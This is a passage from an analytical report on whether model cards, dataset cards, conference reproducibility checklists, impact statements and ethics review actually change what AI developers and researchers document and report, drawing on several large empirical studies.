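| July 2022 | All 6,758 datasets | 28.5% | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
| October 2022 | All 74,970 models | 42.8% | *What's documented in AI?* |
| March 2023 | All 24,065 datasets | 30.9% | Yang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 2,000 most downloaded models | 93.5% | Gao and colleagues |
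| 2025 | All models | About two thirds | *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* |
| January 2026 | 500 most downloaded open-weight models | 99.6% | Chae and colleagues |

These studies did not all define a card the same way, so small differences between them mean little. But the number of cards grew too much for differing definitions to explain. *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research* (Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.4 million models by March 2025. If two thirds of those had a card, there were over 900,000 cards, up from about 22,000 less than three years earlier.

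The number of models without cards matters less than it might seem, because most models are rarely downloaded. Suryani and colleagues found that almost half of all models had no downloads. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman counted 2.9 million models in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), and only 3.3% had more than 100 downloads. A missing card on a student's abandoned experiment probably harms nobody. The content of the cards for widely used models is more important.

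### What developers fill in and what they leave out

*What's documented in AI?* used keywords to check which sections each of the 32,111 cards had.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 42.8% of models had a card, and about 7.5% had a card with a section on limitations. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling. The 2% figure for environmental impact overstates how often developers wrote that section themselves, because 542 of the 639 sections matched the template text of two tools that build models automatically and write part of the card.

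Some model cards include a section heading but leave the section empty. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards and found that 31% had nothing under the heading for intended use. Only one card (0.3%) included ethical considerations.

The text that does exist is often vague. Bhat and colleagues cite a language model whose card described it as Dutch but did not specify whether it was suited to news, social media or speech. They contrast it with Nvidia's card for a model that finds people in images. A programmer building a security camera could learn from that card that the model may miss people in dim light and anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. Developers also copy text, and Gao and colleagues found so many cards with identical passages on ethics that they had to group the duplicates before analysing them.

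Dataset cards have the same gaps. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, Yang and colleagues found that descriptions of the data and its structure took up about 70% of the text, while the section on social impact, biases and limitations took up 2.1%. A third of all dataset cards had a section on how to use the data, although the template did not include one. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) looked at 100 popular datasets on four sites, including Hugging Face, and found that usage was the best documented topic. The datasets had very poor information on how their makers had generated the data and who would maintain it.

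Cards for popular models seem to mention risk more often than they used to. Chae and colleagues found safety-related content in 75.2% of their 500. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, though the cards in that sample were typically about twice as long as most popular cards. Both studies used broader definitions, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 39% from 2022. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, so a bare warning that a model "may generate harmful content" would count. They complain that many safety sections consist of such warnings and don't describe how anyone tested the model or how it failed.

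Even widely downloaded models can still have striking gaps in their documentation. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI image model with 5.8 million downloads and an almost entirely incomplete card. It also reports that only 37.8% of 760,460 models declared a licence in a form that software can read. Erfan and colleagues ran a tool that turns a model's page into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. For the 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, the fields that the format requires were always present, but information on limitations and environmental impact was weak or missing.

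### Different headings and missing topics

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people would compare models by their cards, but this is difficult when cards have different layouts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards, along with documents from five leading AI companies, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

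Letting people adapt the model card probably helped it spread, as Rogers found with other innovations. But it also means that a search for "limitations" will miss some cards that discuss them under another heading, so some of the low figures for particular sections may be underestimates.

Mamirov and colleagues also judged how much detail the 100 cards gave. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing needs and its test scores. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, many of them only superficially.

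*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with what ethicists and regulators want to know, using a list of 43 ethical requirements drawn from 26 guidelines and several other sources. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models then trending on Hugging Face. None of the ten contained anything on explainability (how a user could find out why the model gave a particular answer) or user autonomy (such as how a person could overrule the model), and they contained almost nothing on fairness.

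Ten cards is a small sample, and not every requirement suits every model. Developers are not responsible for all of the omissions, because the original model card proposal covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. It omits explainability and user autonomy, so a developer could complete every section and still leave them out. But developers also leave out fairness, even though Mitchell and colleagues designed the card largely around it.

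### What happened when researchers added cards

Developers might write better cards if cards brought them users. *What's documented in AI?* tested whether they do in November 2022. The researchers picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One researcher, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. They uploaded 26 cards in one week and 16 in the next. They then compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after with those of 92 similar models they had left alone.

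In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and a holiday should affect the comparison models too. The batch that showed an effect had only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could account for much of that effect.

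Even a solid increase would not show how much was due to a paragraph on limitations and how much to a clear description or a working code example, because the new cards differed from the old ones in everything at once. It also would not show whether anyone read the cards, or whether the people who downloaded the models used them more appropriately.

At the experiment's rate of 40 minutes per card, writing cards for the 42,859 models that lacked one in October 2022 would have taken about 28,600 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work for one person. The number of models was also doubling every 22 weeks. Hugging Face staff wrote cards for a few important models, but they could not have written them for every model.

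### What happened when software prompted developers

Bhat and colleagues wrote DocML to change developers' behaviour while they are still building a model. It is an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples, and warns users about empty sections before they export the card.

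The researchers tested DocML on 16 people, split at random into two groups of eight, only one of which had the tool. Everyone first learned about model cards. Each person then got a notebook with a poor, incomplete card and spent about 40 minutes on two tasks, which involved choosing or building a model and updating its documentation.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight without it did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If DocML had no effect and three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, the chance that all three would be in the DocML group is 56/560, or 10%.

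DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers planted three inconsistencies between the card and the notebook, and people with DocML fixed nine in total, while those without it fixed ten. But it did help people find the relevant code and keep their notebook and card consistent as they made changes.

Bhat and colleagues say that a laboratory is a poor place to test a prompt, because they had just reminded both groups that model cards exist. In ordinary work the prompt might matter more, since nobody else is reminding people about model cards. Or people might learn to dismiss it, as they do many other on-screen warnings.

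### Why so many cards are thin

A default template makes documents easier to produce but does much less to improve their contents. The best evidence for this comes from another part of the study by Bhat and colleagues, which checked 132 model documents against 22 questions based on the original proposal. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the requested information as README files on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards, which suggests that the label "Model Card" adds very little. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, contained more. Those developers may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that choosing the format freely improves a card.

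The usual explanation for thin model cards is that nobody checks them, whereas a paper's reviewers may object if it has no limitations section. This explains why developers can publish thin cards, but not why they write about training four times as often as they write about limitations. If the lack of checking were the only cause, one would expect all the sections to be about equally thin.

Developers seem to write down what they already know, such as the training settings, and what helps people run the model. Describing limitations can take extra tests, and it means publishing the model's weaknesses. *What's documented in AI?* cites Hugging Face's own user research, which found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

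Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers regard the card as marketing. That would produce the same pattern, and readers cannot tell from a card whether its author was hiding a fault or had never looked for one. Lack of time or interest is the more likely reason for the many people who upload a model that nobody downloads. Large companies have outsiders to satisfy, so Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations produce documents for that purpose fits them better.

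In 2022, cards for the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards, as one might expect if users cared about documentation. But among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads had practically no relation to how many safety-related terms a card contained. Bhat and colleagues also found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models and the next 270. Popularity seems to indicate whether anyone looks after a model, but to make little difference beyond that.

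In Chae and colleagues' data, the number of safety terms in a model card depended heavily on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Long boilerplate raises the count, so this does not show that Meta and Google tested their models better. But it does suggest that a company's own habits shape its cards more than user demand does.

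Checking whether documentation is complete has also become cheap. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search for and grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, for less than $3 in total. A platform could afford to do this for every popular model and send back cards with empty sections. Checking whether a stated limitation is true, or whether the developer has left out a worse one, would be much harder because someone would have to test the model.

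Writing model cards is also becoming easier. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is one of several efforts to have language models write them. This could help users of models that would otherwise have no documentation, but developers would skip the thinking that Gebru and colleagues wanted documentation to prompt.

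## Do conference checklists change what researchers report?

A conference checklist ought to have more effect than a model card template, because authors face reviewers and the organisers can reject their papers. Usually nobody objects when a developer leaves part of a model card blank. A checklist's effect is also easier to test, because conferences had published papers in much the same format for years before the first checklist, and researchers can compare what authors reported before and after.

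### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

Pineau and colleagues describe two other measures that NeurIPS launched alongside its checklist. Under a new policy, the organisers would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that present experiments with a new algorithm. A reproducibility challenge invited people to repeat the experiments in accepted papers, often as a final project for a university course. Participants from 73 institutions took on 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports.

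Some researchers objected to any policy on code. They said that their data was confidential or their software proprietary, that nobody else could afford to run the largest experiments, and that people who reuse code also reuse its mistakes. The organisers let authors wait until the final version of an accepted paper to supply code, or decline to supply it at all.

Fewer than half of the papers at NeurIPS 2018 came with code. In 2019, 40% of initial submissions and 74.4% of the final versions of accepted papers did. The checklist and the code policy began at the same time, so the increase may not be due to the checklist. ICML also reached 67% in 2019 with a policy that encouraged code, a year before it introduced its own version of the checklist.

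Some of the answers on the 2019 forms were odd. For 87% of submissions, researchers said they had clearly defined the statistics they used. Yet for 36%, they said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply, even though only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Among reviewers, 34% found the answers useful for judging a paper. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers.

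### How the checklist spread

AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, introduced checklists in 2021. ICLR added an optional reproducibility statement in 2022, and ICML's checklist is usually dated to 2023. ICML based its checklist on the one at NeurIPS, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024). DiMaggio and Powell would expect this sort of copying when nobody knows what works.

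Conferences enforce their checklists very differently. IJCAI gave authors a checklist but did not collect the answers (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023, *Reproducibility in NLP*). NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper on AI email assistants, includes the current NeurIPS instructions, which ask authors to answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer in one or two sentences. Authors may answer no if they give a reason. Reviewers consider the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the paper.

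### A test on 56,800 papers

The largest test of these checklists comes from Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They collected all 56,800 main-track papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI between 2014 and 2024, and kept the 52,328 that reported experiments. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each paper for seven items:

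- a link to the code
- the use of a dataset that anyone can get
- how the authors split the data between training and testing
- pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in near-plain language
- the hardware
- the software, with version numbers
- the settings of the experiment.

The researchers labelled 160 random papers by hand to check the model. It was right about hardware in 97.5% of them, about code in 93% and about experimental settings in 80%. Errors of this size matter little for a rise of 50 points but could hide a small one.

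Reporting improved over the decade. The share of papers with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share that used open data rose from 68% to 91%. The share that reported at least five of the seven items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024.

To test whether checklists caused this, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to each item's yearly figures from before a conference introduced its checklist and another to the figures from then on. They reasoned that the second line would be steeper if the checklist worked. Seven items at five conferences gave 35 comparisons. The figure for code at NeurIPS, for example, rose by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 afterwards.

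Only 15 of the 35 trends steepened. If checklists made no difference, about half would steepen by chance, and 15 or more would do so 84% of the time. The study therefore gives no sign that checklists sped up reporting in general.

| Conference | Checklist | Code, points a year before and after | Hardware, points a year before and after | Trends that steepened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.0, then 4.9 | 0.8, then 11.7 | 5 of 7 |
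| AAAI | 2021 | 4.5, then 4.4 | 1.1, then 1.9 | 1 of 7 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.8, then 5.2 | −0.3, then 1.2 | 4 of 7 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 4.9, then 0.0 | 1.6, then 2.2 | 3 of 7 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.7, then 1.4 | 1.6, then 7.4 | 2 of 7 |

The checklists did not all cover the same items. In Coakley and colleagues' data, trends steepened in 11 of the 25 cases (44%) where a conference's checklist or guideline asked for the item, and in 4 of the 10 (40%) where it did not. If the forms had a strong effect, the gap would probably be much larger.

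Hardware reporting is the exception. Its trend steepened at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the rate of increase went from less than one point a year to nearly twelve, enough to add almost 60 points between 2019 and 2024. Part of the increase may have another cause, since hardware reporting also sped up slightly at ICLR, whose guideline did not mention it. But the two largest increases were at NeurIPS and ICML, which use the same form. An effect is plausible because hardware is easy to report. Authors know which machines they used and can name them in one sentence, but often have no other reason to do so.

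### What the comparison can miss

A checklist could raise the share of papers that report an item without making that share grow faster. Suppose the share starts at 40% and grows by two points a year, reaching 48% after four years. A checklist then raises it to 63% at once, and it continues to grow by two points a year. A test that compares only the growth rates before and after the checklist would find no effect, even though the checklist added 15 points.

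The figures for code are consistent with such a jump. Across the five conferences, the share of papers with code rose by 56 points in ten years. The two fitted lines account for about 46 of these (four years at 4.24 points and five at 5.76), which leaves roughly 10 for the step from 2018 to 2019, about twice the rise in a normal year. This estimate is rough because the lines only approximate the yearly figures. NeurIPS and ICML also had new code policies in 2019, so even if the jump was real, it could not be attributed entirely to the checklist.

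Before 2019 the use of open data was rising by about 3.5 percentage points a year. At that pace it would have passed 100% around 2023, so growth had to slow with or without a checklist. Code sharing had more room to grow, but growth often slows once most people have adopted a practice. A checklist that kept growth steady would therefore appear to have had no effect.

The periods after the checklists were introduced are also short. ICML's covers only two years, so its second "trend" is just the difference between 2023 and 2024. Pineau and colleagues report that ICML adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020. If they are right, three of the years that Coakley and colleagues count as "before" may already show its influence.

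Checklists at one conference can also influence papers at another. Authors often resubmit papers rejected by NeurIPS to ICML or ICLR, with the hardware paragraph still in them. This would raise reporting at those conferences before they had a checklist, making their own checklists look less effective. Authors may also choose a conference partly by what it requires. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this. A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but none of the five conferences appears to have run one.

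The study still weakens some earlier claims considerably. In 2024, Gundersen and colleagues relied on the NeurIPS report to write that checklists had probably made code and data sharing more common. The study, which Gundersen also co-wrote, found no evidence of this two years later. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites the NeurIPS programme as having over 75% of submissions include materials for reproduction "when prompted by a checklist". The closest figure in the NeurIPS report is 74.4%, which covers only accepted papers and comes from a year with a new code policy. These claims did not account for the trend before the checklist. Code sharing was already growing by about five percentage points a year, which is enough to explain most of its rise. The checklist may still have produced a one-off gain of a few points.

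### Are 64% of papers reproducible?

Coakley and colleagues also estimate how many papers another team could reproduce, meaning that the team would reach the same conclusions from the materials the authors shared. Their answer is 28% for 2014 and 64% for 2024. They did not rerun any experiments. They took success rates from the replication study by Gundersen and colleagues, 86% for papers with code and open data and 33% for papers with open data alone, and applied them to the share of papers in each group. For 2024 the sum is:

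64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 = 55% + 9% = 64%

The other 9% of papers used closed data. The replication study gives no success rate for these, so the estimate in effect counts them as failures. Without them, it would be 70%.

The two success rates come from few papers. Gundersen and colleagues chose 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the remaining 22. They reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data, and 5 of the 15 that shared only data. If one more of the seven had failed, the estimate for 2024 would be 55% instead of 64%. A standard 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 7 runs from 49% to 97%.

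"Reproduced" also includes partial successes, which make up four of the five papers with data alone. One of the papers with code counted because the only experiment the team completed, out of ten, agreed with the original. Famous papers may be easier to reproduce than most, which would make the estimate too high. The 40-hour limit could make it too low, since a team with more time might have succeeded more often.

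The two studies also define open code differently. Gundersen and colleagues counted code only if they could find it, whereas Coakley and colleagues only required a paper to mention a link. The estimate suggests that more papers now come with the materials for a replication, but it is poor evidence for any particular success rate.

The replication study also casts doubt on the value of the checklists' clearest success, the increase in hardware reporting. Gundersen and colleagues did not find that information about hardware mattered for reproducing a result. Information about data mattered more, and the team could not reproduce any of the four papers that did not explain how the data was split. With only 22 papers, this could be chance. After the conferences introduced checklists, reporting of data splits grew more slowly or fell at four of the five, with NeurIPS the exception.

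### What is behind the links

Public code has become less common again since the period that Coakley and colleagues studied. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) measured the share of accepted papers with public code at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. After several years of growth, the share fell markedly at all five conferences in 2025, though at ICLR it had been falling since 2023.

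A compulsory checklist did not prevent a decline in code sharing at NeurIPS. Authors are free to answer that they haven't shared code, and companies especially may have more to lose from sharing it now that AI is so profitable. Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average, so sharing may be rewarded, but Hicsonmez and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Researchers may share code more often when they expect a paper to be popular.

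Code that people can download may still be hard to run. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, looked for standard files in the code behind 2024 papers. Only 39.2% of ICML projects had a file listing the other software they need, although a programmer can create one with a single command. Since 2020, NeurIPS has published advice to include this file and a licence, without which others have little right to reuse the code. Yet NeurIPS projects had no more of these files than ICML or ICLR projects, and the fewest licences of the three. The projects were examined in 2025, so some may have changed since the conference, but there is no obvious reason why that would affect NeurIPS most.

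### Do authors answer honestly?

The studies so far looked at papers and code, but the checklists themselves show how seriously authors take the questions. Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 anonymous checklists from four natural language processing (NLP) conferences in 2020 and 2021. NLP is the part of AI that deals with human language. Authors had to complete the checklist, but could answer no to every question and still submit their paper.

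Papers with more yes answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of yes answers, that number accounted for about half the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). It would account for far less of the variation between individual papers. The correlation also doesn't show that filling in the checklist improves a paper's chances, because careful researchers probably both report more and write better papers.

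The exception was the 664 papers, about 6% of the total, whose authors answered yes to every question. Their acceptance rates were between 3.3 and 9.9 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors ticked every box just to get past the form. If so, reviewers seem to have judged the papers themselves rather than the checklist answers, as the organisers wanted.

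Some checklist answers depend on the kind of paper. Submissions that collected new data were accepted 5.1 percentage points less often than others, and skipped questions about data did not explain the gap. A conference that directly rewarded yes answers could easily favor some topics over others.

To look for an effect of the checklist, Magnusson and colleagues also compared its answers with an earlier study in which researchers had checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand. Authors now reported eight of ten items more often. But this compares self-reports with an independent check, and authors tend to overstate what they report. About 46% of submissions claimed to link to code. If these claims were as accurate as those at NeurIPS in 2019, where reviewers confirmed 71.5% of them, the true figure would be 33%. Reporting also barely changed between the four conferences, so any gain from the checklist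 seems to have come at the start.

Reviewers found this checklist more useful than the NeurIPS one. At the two conferences that asked them, 77% rated it somewhat or very useful. The comparison is only rough, because NeurIPS reviewers could also say that they had not read the checklist answers.

### When the answers are public

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing completed checklists to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, did so for its 2025 papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collected all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. The ACL checklist covers ethics as well as reproducibility, and authors are supposed to explain every "no" answer.

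In the main track, 44.9% of the 2,074 explanations for a "no" answer were brief or empty. Jinnath and Zhao call these "poor or bad-faith", which is too harsh. They judged explanations by word count alone and treated anything up to ten words as brief, though they admit that ten words can be enough. For example, "We used the default settings" fully answers a question about settings. The 213 empty boxes, about 10% of the explanations, are better evidence of surface compliance.

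When asked whether their paper discusses any potential risks of the work, 53% of authors did not answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing risks, but the analysis includes only 223 explanations for a "no" to this question, from about 12% of main-track papers. Most of the others presumably answered "not applicable", which may be reasonable for, say, a paper on grammar. Of the 223 explanations, 17.1% were empty, the highest share for any question, compared with 3.1% for a question on the use of AI assistants. Some "yes" answers were also unreliable, because the authors pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings.

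The study found that 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) had checklists that contradicted themselves. Their authors answered no to a general question and yes to one that depends on it, for instance by saying that they had used no human annotators and then that they had reported how they paid them. The rate was 18.1% in the Findings track, which is for papers with a narrower contribution. The abstract says that 6% of all checklists contained contradictions, but the paper never explains this number. It matches neither the rate for the two tracks combined, about 17%, nor the share of main-track checklist sections with contradictions, about 3%. The 15.5% is the figure to use, since the paper defines it and gives the counts behind it.

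A contradiction shows that an author filled in the form carelessly, not that the paper lacks the information. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should disable the dependent questions after a "no" and reject empty explanations. Disabling the questions would be an easy way to prevent all the contradictions, but rejecting empty explanations might just produce more answers like "not applicable to our work".

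EMNLP authors apparently knew that their answers would be public, but some still left boxes empty. It is unclear whether making the answers public helped at all, because nobody has compared these forms with similar ones that stayed private.

### An AI assistant for the checklist

NeurIPS tried giving authors feedback before they submitted their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that compared each answer on the 15-question checklist with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors used it voluntarily, and reviewers never saw the results. The assistant received 234 submissions, including repeat submissions of the same paper.

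About 70% of the 63 authors who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. Among 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracy and 14 reported excessive strictness. The assistant flagged at least 8 of the 15 answers for improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them, which gives an author little idea of where the serious problems are.

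The authors who came back with a second version show what people did with the advice. Goldberg and colleagues compared 40 such pairs:

- In 39, the author had rewritten at least one explanation. Over half of the rewritten explanations were at least twice as long as before.
- In 22, the author had changed at least one answer. One of these authors had simply not filled in the form the first time, and most of the others changed a single answer.
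- Three authors changed their answer on error bars from no to yes, which suggests that they added some to the paper.

The survey results were similar. Of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better explanations on the form and 6 mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. So the assistant seems to have improved the forms more than the papers. The comparison of versions may exaggerate this, because it covered only the forms, not the rest of each paper. There was also no comparison group, and some authors would have revised their answers before the deadline anyway.

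Longer explanations are not necessarily more truthful. Goldberg and colleagues found that an author could get a more lenient assessment by having an AI model rewrite the explanations, even if the justifications were invented. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) similarly argues that the assistant can check whether a paper claims to report error bars, but that someone who made up the results can complete the form as easily as anyone else.

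To catch that, a reviewer has to look at the experiment. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their experiment logs, their model's raw outputs, and a short program that computes the reported scores from those outputs. Five experienced reviewers who tried checking the scores took about 5 minutes with a simple program and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one. At an hour each, checking the 4,035 papers accepted to the main track of NeurIPS 2024 would have taken about 4,000 hours, and checking the rejected papers too would have taken many more. Someone determined to cheat could still forge the outputs.

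## Can peer review make researchers consider harm?

Authors already know the answers to most questions on a reproducibility checklist. It is harder for them to say whether their work could harm anyone, because they have to predict its effects, often from uses they never planned. Since 2020, conferences have tried to get such predictions through peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and advise on whether to accept it.

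### From a proposal to a checklist question

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues proposed using peer review to make researchers face the negative effects of their work. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, their aims included more openness about those effects and more thought about how to reduce them.

NeurIPS took up the idea in 2020, asking researchers for impact statements that considered "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as benefits. Its guidance was contradictory. NeurIPS said on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. About 9% of submissions had no statement, though accepted papers had to include one before publication.

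The statement also came late. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* points out that authors have finished their research by the time they submit a paper. Universities' institutional review boards (IRBs), by contrast, assess a study on people before it starts. But asking early is not enough. In one experiment, a British funder required nanoscience researchers to list their projects' risks in grant applications. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

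NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year. Its new chairs had concluded from a survey that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. In 2021, authors instead answered a checklist question, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, note that this discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements, but they could use it for more results.

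### What conferences ask for in 2026

| Conference | What authors must do | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Answer a checklist question about positive and negative effects | Discuss the effects anywhere in the paper |
| ICML 2026 | Include an impact statement | Copy a ready-made one |
| ICLR 2026 and 2027 | Read the code of ethics and acknowledge it | Add an ethics statement of up to a page |

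ICML has the strictest written rule, but it supplies two sentences that authors can use word for word if their work has only the usual consequences of advancing machine learning. The second mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML does encourage authors to consider whether to write more, and reminds them that ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper. ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines excuse authors from covering every speculative use of a general-purpose method. This is reasonable for a new proof about optimisation, but much of the most influential AI research also concerns general-purpose methods.

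NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm. For papers submitted in September 2026, ICLR made a statement on the use of AI tools compulsory but kept its ethics statement optional.

Two papers from late 2026 show how differently authors answer the NeurIPS question. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that it proposes no system anyone could deploy and that its authors know of no direct path from their result to a specific effect on society. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) concerns models that predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. It justifies its answer by calling itself "a deep benchmark analysis" of certain trends, and does not name an effect on anyone.

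### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers published at NeurIPS 2020. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors contributed mainly by analysing such questions.

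Only 10% of authors opted out, as NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work, but the differences between fields were large:

| Field | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

The authors' affiliations made less difference. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers written only by academics and 7% for papers written only by company researchers, though the 7% comes from just eight statements. Statements averaged 182 words in papers with only American affiliations and 135 words in papers with only Chinese ones. Ashurst and colleagues suggest different attitudes to ethics as one reason, but writing in a second language could also explain a gap of this size.

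The researchers counted synonyms to see whether authors favoured benefits over harms. Words like "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words like "negative" 3.6 times. Words like "strength" were about twice as common as words like "limitation". The researchers admit this measure is crude, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without using any of these words.

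*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* gives a better idea of what the statements contained, because its researchers read 300 of them, chosen at random. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and one group declared that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others added a single warning at the end, for example that any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and error) might have military uses. That is true of thousands of papers, so readers learn nothing about this one from it. Still others argued that they had only improved an existing technology, so they were unlikely to make misuse easier. The researchers did not report how common each pattern was, so we don't know how many statements were one-sided.

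Efficiency was the most common topic, appearing in 30% of statements, and authors mostly treated it as a technical benefit. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Only 10% mentioned the environment, and only 6% mentioned jobs. Some authors used "bias" without making clear whether they meant discrimination or statistical error. The field already discussed most of these concerns, but the requirement was partly meant to get the people who knew a method best to point out problems that others had missed.

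Researchers differed on whether theoretical work had consequences to discuss. In 9% of the statements, authors indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, authors described possible consequences even though their work was theoretical.

Researchers were mostly unenthusiastic. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 of them in 2020, most of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. They found "nonchalance" about the statement and a feeling that it was a "burden", although the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it and just under half had spent less than one. Some supporters of the requirement thought the most valuable part was having to think about the question. It is also encouraging that 16% sought outside help, but that is only about eight people.

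### From a flag to a decision

Impact statements rely on authors to raise concerns about their own work. Ethics review lets other people raise them. The process at NeurIPS in 2026 has five steps:

1. A reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the reviews, flags a paper for a possible breach of the code of ethics.
2. Ethics reviewers read it, comment on the risks and suggest remedies. NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to take up to five papers.
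3. The authors see the comments and can reply.
4. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account.
5. The program chairs, who run the selection, decide. They can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is, but the ethics reviewers cannot.

ICML's process is similar. Its reviewers choose from categories such as privacy, fairness and legal compliance, and suspected fraud or plagiarism goes straight to the program chairs.

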